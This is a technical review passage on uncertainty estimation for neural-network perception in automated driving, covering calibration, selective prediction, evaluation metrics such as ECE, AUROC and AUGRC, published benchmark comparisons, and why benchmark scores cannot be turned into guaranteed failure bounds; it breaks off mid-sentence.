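# Uncertainty estimates in learned perception: what benchmarks show, what can be guaranteed, and what safety requires

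## What does it mean for a perception network to report its own uncertainty?

Learned perception uses a trained neural network to turn camera, lidar or radar data into objects or scene labels. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles use it to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. These networks make mistakes, and engineers cannot list in advance which images will cause them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to attach a confidence score to each output, a number that estimates how likely the output is to be right. Uncertainty estimation is the field that produces and tests these scores.

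Suppose a car has a forward-facing camera, and a network draws boxes around the objects in each frame and labels each one as a pedestrian, cyclist or static object. A braking system then acts on the labels. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use a nearly identical example to explain why they want good confidence scores. They say the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking if the network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction.

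### Where the score comes from

For each box, the last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the label, and that $p_k$ is the usual confidence score. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for pedestrian, cyclist and static object give about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the box is labeled "pedestrian" with a score of 0.84. Doubling all three logits doesn't change the ranking but raises the score to 0.98.

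The softmax formula divides a total of one among the classes, so a score of 0.84 for "pedestrian" only compares that label with the other available labels. Nothing in the formula makes the score an 84% chance of being right, and an image that resembles none of the classes still gets a label. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a two-class problem in which a network assigns a point far from all training data to class 1 with probability 1. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) rotated a handwritten 1. A standard network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probability for the wrong digits.

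Training labels also encourage overconfident outputs because they put all the probability on the correct class, as Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*. Guo and colleagues add that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its scores.

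Four alternatives to the plain softmax score recur in the literature.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout, proposed by Gal and Ghahramani, keeps dropout on in operation and runs the same frame through the network many times. The average of the softmax outputs gives the prediction, and their spread gives a measure of uncertainty.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced deep ensembles. The method trains several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. When the networks disagree about a box, the averaged probabilities are spread more evenly across the classes and the box's score falls.

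Sensoy and colleagues' evidential networks replace the softmax with a layer that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The uncertainty is $u = K/S$, where $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. For example, with three classes, twelve units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for the other two give $S = 15$ and $u = 0.2$.

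Learned confidence gives the network a second output, $c$, between 0 and 1, alongside its class output. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) train the network by replacing its predicted probabilities $p$ with the mixture $c\,p + (1-c)\,y$, where $y$ is the true label, and adding a penalty proportional to $-\log c$ to the loss. They compare this to an exam in which students can take hints but lose a few marks for doing so. A low $c$ reduces the total loss only on images the network would otherwise get wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) makes explicit that the network gets no hints in operation, and $c$ then serves as the confidence score.

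Dropout and ensembles need several passes per frame, which is awkward for a braking system that must react immediately, while the evidential and learned-confidence methods need only one. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS compared all four, but its *How to teach AI to question itself* does not name any of them as best suited to a particular use.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A pedestrian far down the road in heavy rain may cover only a few blurred pixels, so no network could be sure of the label. A person in a carnival costume, close by and in good light, is easy to see, but a network may still be unsure because its training data held nothing similar. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, call the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from noisy data, aleatoric, and the second, which comes from lack of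 knowledge, epistemic. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Kendall and Gal estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty rose along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty rose on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one case the network failed to mark out the footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty rose there. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. For a braking system, those are surely among the inputs that matter most.

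A single score can hide whether uncertainty comes from noise or from missing knowledge. Suppose the evidential network assigns twelve units of evidence to each of the three classes. The expected probabilities are one third each, and $u$ is $3/39$, or about 0.08. With no evidence for any class, the expected probabilities are still one third each, but $u$ is 1. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) relates the expected probabilities to the noise and the amount of evidence to the missing knowledge.

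*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) notes that most methods that output uncertainty directly target the aleatoric kind, while dropout and ensembles typically approximate the epistemic kind. However, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared numerous estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that they do not yet separate the two kinds in practice. An output's "epistemic" label is therefore better evidence of what its designers wanted it to measure than of what it measures.

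### Accepting an output or falling back

A braking system must either brake or not, so it cannot act directly on a continuous score such as 0.84. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that, in safety engineering terms, a fault is either present or absent, and the continuous number is only a tool for deciding which. The usual way to decide is selective prediction, which accepts outputs whose uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects the rest.

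When a perception system rejects a prediction as too uncertain, the vehicle needs another safe way to act. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, describe a vehicle with two paths, a high-performance path with learned perception and a fallback path built from classical methods. The fallback path has limited functions, but it can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as stopping on the hard shoulder. In the braking example, the vehicle might slow down and rely on radar. It must not delete the uncertain box, as many detectors do with every box below some score, because that treats a possible pedestrian as empty road.

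Once a threshold is set, each output has one of four outcomes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) arranges these in a two-by-two table. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 boxes whose true labels are known.

| | Correct label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (accepted) | 900: the system works as intended | 10: the system acts on an error |
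| Uncertain (rejected) | 60: a needless fallback | 30: the fallback handles the error |

The most dangerous outcome is an incorrect label with a high certainty score. If the network labels a pedestrian as a static object with a low score, the fallback can still prevent a collision. If the score is high, the braking system acts on the wrong label and no fallback starts. These high-certainty errors also differ in severity. Mistaking a static object for a pedestrian causes an unnecessary stop, while mistaking a pedestrian for a static object may kill someone, so Aravantinos and Schlicht want engineers to list such confusions as separate faults. Needless fallbacks are also a problem, since a network that gave every box a low score would never make a high-certainty error but would keep the car in fallback permanently.

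Two ratios summarise the table. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that selective prediction keeps, here 910 of 1,000, or 91%. Many papers call this coverage, but that word has a different meaning in the statistics of prediction sets. The selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs, here 10 of 910, or 1.1%, against 4% if the system accepted everything. Henne and colleagues use the remaining error rate, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs, here 1.0%. The two error figures are close only because the acceptance rate is high. A much stricter threshold might accept 20 boxes, 2 of them wrong. The remaining error rate would then fall to 0.2%, but the selective risk would rise to 10%, so one in ten of the boxes the braking system relied on would be wrong.

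All of this applies only to boxes the network draws. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, there is no label or score to reject, and the pedestrian appears in none of the four cells. A detector that misses 5 pedestrians in 100 and labels the other 95 correctly has a selective risk of zero. Aravantinos and Schlicht list a missed pedestrian as a separate fault from a missed bicycle and from a wrong label. The problem is somewhat smaller for networks that label every pixel, because the pixels of a missed person still get scores along with their wrong labels, though those scores may be high.

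### When a score is calibrated

Confidence scores are calibrated when outputs scored at $p$ are correct a share $p$ of the time, on average over a stated distribution. Of 100 boxes scored at 0.8, about 80 should have the right label. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the score, and the probability runs over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. That last clause matters a good deal. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.9, 800 of them from daytime and 200 from night. If 760 of the daytime labels and 140 of the night labels are right, the total is 900 and the score is perfectly calibrated over the mixture. At night it is right only 70% of the time.

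Calibration is separate from accuracy, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress. It is also separate from how well the scores help reject wrong outputs. A network that is right on 96% of boxes and gives every box a score of 0.96 is calibrated, but a threshold can only accept all of its boxes or none. A threshold can still work well when every score is far too high, as long as wrong outputs score lower than right ones.

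No one can check a single uncertainty score, because the label records only whether the box contains a pedestrian, not how uncertain the network should have been. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) lists this difficulty among the reasons safety-critical applications have been slow to adopt uncertainty estimates. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that in methods that sample, the spread of the outputs guarantees nothing about the error, because repeated passes through a network produce only more of its own outputs, whereas repeating an experiment produces new observations of the world. They suggest counting how many faults an uncertainty threshold catches on test data instead of interpreting individual scores. This seems right for a braking system, although results on test data don't guarantee the same performance on the road.

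### What a guarantee has to state

Requirements for uncertainty estimates are often less definite than they sound. Sicking and colleagues imagine a factory where a network inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a human, with the requirement that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect. Another requirement, for medical scans, forbids any output unless the system is "99.5% certain about it". The factory rule specifies an error and a limit, but not whether the limit must hold for every batch or only over a year, or whether it must still hold when the lighting changes. The medical rule constrains only the system's confidence score, which implies an error rate only if it is calibrated for the scans in question.

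A guarantee about learned perception needs four parts:

1. The quantity bounded. Selective risk, the share of pedestrians missed and the number of errors per hour of driving are different quantities, and a limit on one is not a limit on another.
2. The limit, as a number.
3. The assumptions about the data, above all how the data used to set the threshold relate to the data met in operation.
4. What the probability is taken over: the next box, the next drive, the random choice of calibration data, or some combination.

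A complete statement for the braking system might be that, on average, at most 1 in 1,000 accepted boxes has a wrong label. The average is over boxes from a single distribution, and the statement assumes that the boxes met in operation and those in the held-out calibration set are independent draws from it. The calibration set is labelled data that engineers keep out of training and use to fix the threshold. The method for choosing the threshold meets the 1 in 1,000 limit for at least 95 of every 100 calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. Conformal prediction and related statistical methods can provide statements with all four parts.

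The statement "at most 1 in 1,000 accepted boxes is wrong" is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over all inputs, so a network that errs rarely by day and often at night can satisfy it. Restricting the statement to night scenes makes it a conditional guarantee, which needs evidence from night scenes. Neither version limits how many pedestrians the network fails to box at all.

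## What have comparisons of uncertainty methods measured and found?

Few studies of uncertainty estimation offer a guarantee with the four parts listed above. Most run several methods on the same labelled test images and rank them by a summary measure. The ranking can change depending on which measure is used.

### The measures

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of scores is from being calibrated. It sorts the $N$ test outputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ by confidence score and compares each bin's accuracy with its average score:

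$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

Suppose that in the table of 1,000 invented boxes above, the 910 accepted boxes have an average score of 0.97 and the 90 rejected boxes an average of 0.60. The two groups' accuracies are 0.989 and 0.667, so with one bin per group the ECE is $0.91 \times 0.019 + 0.09 \times 0.067$, or about 0.023. The network that gave every box a score of 0.96 would have an ECE of zero, even though its scores cannot separate right outputs from wrong ones.

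AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. In this setting it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score $g$ than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\bigl(g(X_{\text{correct}}) > g(X_{\text{wrong}})\bigr)$$

The measure is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when some threshold accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. It does not reflect how many errors the network makes.

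The risk-acceptance curve shows the selective risk at every possible threshold. Let $e_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. A threshold $\tau$ on the confidence score then gives a selective risk $r$ and an acceptance rate $a$:

$$r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}, \qquad a(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau]$$

The area under the curve, $\int_0^1 r\,da$, is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates, and lower is better. Most papers call this area AURC, where the C stands for coverage.

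Henne and colleagues pair the remaining error rate (RER) with a remaining accuracy rate (RAR). With $n_{CI}$ certain but incorrect outputs and $n_{CC}$ certain and correct ones, the two rates are:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{n_{CI}}{N}, \qquad \text{RAR} = \frac{n_{CC}}{N}$$

For the 1,000 boxes, the remaining error rate (RER) is 1% and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is 90%. Their sum is the acceptance rate, and RER/(RER + RAR) is the selective risk. Reporting both rates shows the problem with the very strict threshold in the earlier example, which has an RER of only 0.2% but accepts few correct boxes, with an RAR of 1.8%.

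### An early comparison made with safety in mind

Henne and colleagues built their 2020 comparison around these two rates because earlier comparisons had mostly examined calibration and unfamiliar inputs, without considering how serious each kind of error is. They tested the plain softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential networks with two image classifiers, VGG16 and a smaller six-layer network closer in size to those used in embedded real-time systems. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a benchmark of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Dropout averaged 100 passes per image. The ensembles had seven members, although five did nearly as well. For each method, they moved the threshold from 0 towards 1 in steps of 0.005 and plotted remaining accuracy against remaining error.

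Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On MNIST, the remaining error rate could fall from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of remaining accuracy, but the methods often differed by only a handful of digit images. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, remaining error fell from almost 12% to 2%, but only if remaining accuracy could drop to 75%. At that setting, the classifier accepts 77% of the images and mislabels about 2.6% of those. The fallback has to handle the other 23%, a rate that would make a vehicle hardly usable, and the classifier had labeled more than half of those images correctly.

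The ranking of the methods below the ensembles depended on the dataset. Learned confidence was a strong second on CIFAR-10, where evidential networks almost matched dropout. On traffic signs, learned confidence, dropout and plain softmax were close together, though the lowest remaining error was higher with softmax than with the others. Evidential networks did so badly on traffic signs with both classifiers that Henne and colleagues left them out of that dataset's results.

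The results also depended on the classifier. With VGG16, repeated dropout passes hardly differed from one another, so their spread carried almost no information. Learned confidence worked considerably better with VGG16 than with the small network, so Henne and colleagues used VGG16 for that method and mostly the small network for the rest. Learned confidence's second place on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to the network. By contrast, plain softmax scores on CIFAR-10 were worse calibrated and less useful for rejecting errors with VGG16 than with the small network.

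### Calibration on corrupted images

Henne and colleagues tested each classifier on images from the same dataset as its training images, but cars also encounter blur, fog and dirt on the lens. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) had already examined this kind of distribution shift by applying 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The comparison included temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on a held-out calibration set. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the distorted versions of each dataset.

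| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling did well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its error rose steeply as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not show this gain, which suggests that the ensembles' advantage doesn't come from size alone. The methods ranked in much the same order on most of the datasets, but on MNIST the best was stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for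 each weight. Ovadia and colleagues found this method hard to get working on ImageNet, which is a good reason to give little weight to the MNIST results of any comparison.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that calibration gets worse as shift increases, whatever the method. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that this holds for older image classifiers, but that current ones stay much more stable and under some real-world shifts have a lower ECE than on ordinary ImageNet images. Some of these newer networks, such as ConvNeXt, are underconfident, meaning that their scores are lower than their accuracy. If accuracy then drops on harder images and the scores drop less, the gap between them narrows. A lower ECE under shift may therefore be partly due to two errors happening to cancel, which would not show that the network had detected that the images were harder.

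### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that four research communities were working on ways to detect wrong outputs, each with its own measures and baselines. Some used AUROC alone, which can be misleading when a method also changes the classifier. A method that lowers accuracy may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC.

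Jaeger and colleagues instead ranked methods by the area under the risk-acceptance curve, which also reflects the classifier's accuracy. Their datasets included wildlife photographs from camera traps, microscope images of tissue, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested each method on ordinary test images and under several shifts, including distorted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes (such as new breeds) and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax score across this range. The best softmax variant was either the plain score or its average over dropout passes, depending on the dataset. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs performed best on images from entirely new classes, especially when these looked nothing like the training data, but not on the other shifts.

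With a convolutional classifier, the learned-confidence method of DeVries and Taylor had an average selective risk of 0.52% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, slightly better than plain softmax at 0.56%. It did worse than softmax on distorted CIFAR-10 images (9.8% against 9.3%) and on the camera-trap photographs (9.6% against 6.2%). The method came second in Henne and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, but these figures suggest that its ranking there is a poor basis for choosing it for other data.

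Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error had lowered the softmax baseline's results. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many different scores to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without any change to the network. Any new method that beat a 32-bit softmax score by a few points may have done so only because of the rounding.

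The area under the risk-acceptance curve has a weakness of its own, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) examine in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. At a very low acceptance rate only a few outputs remain, so a single wrong one makes the selective risk enormous. Take 1,000 outputs with one error. If the error has the highest score of all, it adds about 11 times as much to the area as it would in the middle of the ranking. Traub and colleagues propose averaging the error rate over all outputs, accepted or not, which for simple right-or-wrong errors is Henne and colleagues' remaining error rate. In the example, an error at the top then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. The resulting measure, AUGRC, combines accuracy and AUROC in one formula:

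$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

A network with 96% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0046. A network with 90% accuracy and a better AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.0095, so it accepts about twice as many errors on average across acceptance rates.

When Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 scoring methods on six datasets, the top three changed on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the older area measure ranked one method above a rival with higher accuracy and higher AUROC, because the rival made a few high-scoring errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Safety engineers have good reason to penalise high-scoring errors heavily, but the older measure's penalty comes from acceptance rates too low for any vehicle to use. The choice of measure doesn't always matter. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) reaches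 the same conclusions with both, though it compares a method with a simpler version of itself.

A classifier can also be accurate under attack but unreliable at rejecting predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares training methods meant to protect classifiers from images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, some of the methods with the highest accuracy under attack had comparatively poor AUGRC, and no existing method was best on every measure.

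### Street scenes and larger networks

Most images in these studies show a single object, whereas a driving network has to handle a whole street. Recent comparisons come closer to this task. Several of them use networks whose first stages were pretrained on very large image collections.

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) took the image encoder of SAM 2, a large pretrained segmentation model, and trained it further to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They then tested it on similar scenes with synthetic rain and fog. Besides dropout and evidential learning, they tried a sub-ensemble, in which ten output stages share one encoder, and test-time augmentation, which averages the outputs for flipped and rescaled copies of the image. They accepted the pixels whose uncertainty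 was below the image's median, about half of them.

| Method | ECE, clear (%) | ECE, rain (%) | ECE, fog (%) | Selective risk, clear (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 7.4 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 5.7 | 203 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 6.5 | 656 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 3.1 | 315 |
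| Evidential learning | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 | 15.6 | 73 |

Clear weather, rain and fog each had a different best-calibrated method. Test-time augmentation had the lowest calibration error in rain and the second highest in fog. The sub-ensemble rejected wrong pixels best in clear weather, catching 92% of them, but it took more than five times as long as the plain network. Dropout took 656 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about nine metres.

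Evidential learning caught only 51% of the wrong pixels in clear weather, while rejecting half the pixels at random would have caught about 50%. In rain it caught 75% but was still the weakest method. On indoor scenes, however, it had the second-best calibration.

In rain, the plain network's mean intersection over union, a measure of how well predicted and true areas overlap, fell from 77% to 47%, while its selective risk stayed almost the same at 7.3%. Selective risk weights every pixel equally, so large areas such as road and buildings dominate it, whereas the overlap measure counts each class equally. A network could therefore miss many of the pedestrians in rain with little effect on its selective risk.

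*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested 39 configurations of dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames across two driving datasets, Cityscapes and the simulated VIPER, and three encoders, including the large pretrained DINOv2. It measured each configuration's calibration and how well it detected failures and flagged images containing unknown objects. The results ranged from about 100% worse than the best plain network to about 75% better, and no pairing of dataset and encoder gave a repeatable improvement. The plain network was often the best choice for detecting failures in panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. DINOv2 was not especially robust under shift, though Smith and Ferrie had difficulty training it.

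Using earlier video frames worked extremely well for flagging unknown objects, but the test images had those objects inserted only into the current frame, so any comparison with the previous frame would expose them. A real obstacle that has been in view for several seconds would also appear in the earlier frames, so its sudden appearance could not be used to detect it.

*GroupEnsemble* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on DETR, a widely used design for networks that draw boxes around objects. An ensemble reduced the plain detector's calibration error from 11.8% to 9.8% on Cityscapes, and from 17.1% to 12.1% in synthetic fog. It hardly improved detection itself in fog, raising average precision from 26.1 to 26.4, and it took 53 milliseconds per image instead of 11. The method that the paper proposes took 18 milliseconds and had calibration errors between those of the plain detector and the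 ensemble. Like selective risk, this calibration error covers only the boxes that the detector draws, here with a score threshold of 0.3.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) argues that labels also limit detection benchmarks. If an annotator missed a distant cyclist, a correct box around that cyclist counts as an error, and a method that gives the box a high confidence score looks overconfident.

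Pretraining on data closer to the task doesn't always improve calibration either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares encoders pretrained on satellite images with general-purpose encoders on satellite-image tasks. The two groups hardly differed on clean images. On distorted images, the satellite encoders had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of distortion and strength, and they tended to be overconfident.

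### Choosing a method

These studies support a shortlist of methods more than a single best one. Ensembles and related methods that need less computation have the most consistent record, but they need more computing time than is available on some vehicles. The plain softmax score, computed with enough numerical precision, performs well enough that any new method should have to beat it. The ranking of the other methods changes so much with the network, the dataset and the weather that engineers need to repeat the comparison on their own system.

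Sicking and colleagues recommend turning the application's requirements into measurable criteria before selecting and testing a method. For the braking example, that would mean setting how often the vehicle may fall back, then comparing methods' selective risk at the corresponding acceptance rate, separately for pedestrians and for night scenes. The area under the curve, which averages over all thresholds, is more useful to researchers developing general methods. Smith and Ferrie suggest first deploying a plain network in a setting where errors are not critical, because it is hard to predict which configuration will work best.

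Comparisons are most conclusive when a method does badly. The evidential networks that failed on traffic signs, and those that rejected street-scene pixels little better than chance, can be ruled out for those uses in the form tested without further statistics. A good score is weaker evidence, because it ranks a method on one test set without bounding how often the method will fail on the road. It also measures only the network's performance, not the whole vehicle's. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that researchers nearly always test run-time supervisors, the components that reject uncertain outputs, on the network's errors, although supervisors are meant to prevent failures of the whole system. One wrong label in a single frame may not affect braking, while the same wrong label over twenty consecutive frames may cause a collision,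 but a benchmark that scores each frame separately counts the second case simply as twenty errors.

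## Why can a good benchmark score not be turned into a bound on failure?

A network for the braking system with a selective risk of 0.1% on a public benchmark could still get more than 1 in 1,000 accepted boxes wrong on the road. This can happen for several independent reasons, so removing one leaves the others in place.

### Averages hide conditions

Imagine a network that labels one object per frame and always reports a score of 0.99. In clear weather, which makes up 99% of frames, it is right 99.5% of the time. In fog, the other 1%, it is right 49.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

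$$0.99 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 0.495 = 0.99,$$

so the network is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. In fog it is nevertheless wrong more often than it is right. Of every 1,000 errors, 505 come from the 1% of frames with fog, and no threshold can reject them, because foggy frames have the same score as clear ones. If the car moves to a valley where fog makes up 30% of winter frames, accuracy falls to 84.5% while the score stays at 0.99.

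*Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this spread of true probabilities among inputs with the same score grouping loss, and gives examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers with high grouping loss. Sicking and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which scores vary, and uncertainty estimates that are too high on harmless inputs offset estimates that are too low on safety-critical ones.

Real detectors show a milder form of the problem. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a single confidence threshold for traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. In fog, the detector missed 25.1% of objects, and its miss rate exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

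Reporting scores separately for each condition helps only for conditions that someone has labeled. A score for the "fog" label can still hide poor performance in fog at dusk with a dirty lens. No statistical method can cover every conceivable condition at once without further assumptions.

### A good ranking does not fix the error rate at a threshold

AUROC does not depend on how many outputs are wrong, but selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, does. If a rule accepts 95% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones, and is applied to 10,000 detections on an easy road and 10,000 on a hard one, its selective risk will be higher on the hard road because more of the detections there are wrong.

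| | Easy road | Hard road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections before selection | 500 (5%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Correct detections accepted | 9,025 | 6,650 |
| Wrong detections accepted | 50 | 300 |
| Selective risk | 0.55% | 4.3% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of detections is wrong and the rule accepts a share $c$ of the correct ones and $w$ of the wrong ones, the selective risk is

$$r = \frac{\pi w}{\pi w + (1-\pi)c}.$$

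On the hard road, the risk is almost eight times as high, and the fallback starts more than three times as often. The AUROC is the same on both roads if the score distribution for correct detections and the one for wrong detections each stay the same.

In practice, harder conditions usually change the scores too. If rain raised every score slightly without changing their order, AUROC would again stay the same, but more wrong detections would pass a fixed threshold. Average precision, the usual summary for object detectors, has a similar limitation. Taylor and colleagues point out that it combines the results at all thresholds, so it does not show how many objects the detector misses at the threshold the car uses.

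One partial remedy is to recalculate a measure for a different mix of cases. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) does this for measures that depend on the share of positive cases in the test set, by computing the value they would have at a chosen reference share. The choice needs care because it can change which classifier scores best. For a car, the share of wrong detections also varies from road to road, and nobody knows it in advance.

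### Calibration error is itself hard to certify

Calibrated scores could help an engineer avoid the threshold problem, because boxes scored at 0.999 would be wrong only once in 1,000 times. But the engineer would first have to show that the scores are calibrated for the road in question, which is often impossible with a finite test set.

Softmax scores vary almost continuously, so most values occur only once in a test set, and the observed accuracy at such a value is either 0 or 1. Sorting scores into bins avoids this by pooling neighbouring values, but errors in opposite directions within a bin then cancel. Suppose one bin holds 100 boxes scored at 0.94, all of them correct, and 100 scored at 0.96, of which 90 are correct. The bin's average score and its accuracy are both 0.95, so its measured error is zero. The true error is 0.06 at both scores, and the boxes with the higher score are less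 reliable.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never overstates the true calibration error, apart from sampling noise. For any fixed set of bins, they also constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their experiments, a recalibrated ImageNet classifier appeared to have a calibration error of about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, a common choice, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large.

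Adding bins does not solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer outputs and chance differences between score and accuracy inflate the estimate. Kumar and colleagues study a correction that subtracts most of this inflation. With it, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, instead of roughly in proportion to the number of bins. The correction works for networks that output a limited set of scores, but when scores are continuous it cannot recover the errors that binning hides. A reported ECE of 2% may therefore be too low because the bins are wide, or too high because they hold too few outputs.

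Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, showed that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of bins. They asked when a calibration guarantee can be distribution-free, meaning valid whatever the form of the data distribution, as long as the calibration data and the operating data come from the same one. Their guarantee requires that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

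$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{score}) - \text{score}\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

They proved that $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero with more data only if the scores take at most countably many values, meaning values that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A guarantee of this kind gives an interval, the score plus or minus $\varepsilon$, for the true probability of being right. If no score ever repeats, one cannot tell from the data whether every outcome is a coin toss or each score has its own fixed outcome, always right or always wrong. An interval that is valid in both cases usually has to contain both 0.5 and the actual outcome, 0 or 1, so its average width is at least $0.5 - \alpha$. Since $\varepsilon$ is half the width, with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is at least 0.2 however much calibration data there is.

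The result rules out such a guarantee for temperature scaling and similar methods, which never map two different scores to the same value. Temperature scaling may still calibrate a particular network well, but no one can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

Histogram binning, by contrast, does allow a guarantee. It replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed there on the held-out calibration set. For $B$ bins, Gupta and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the true accuracy $\pi_b$ of every bin $b$ satisfies

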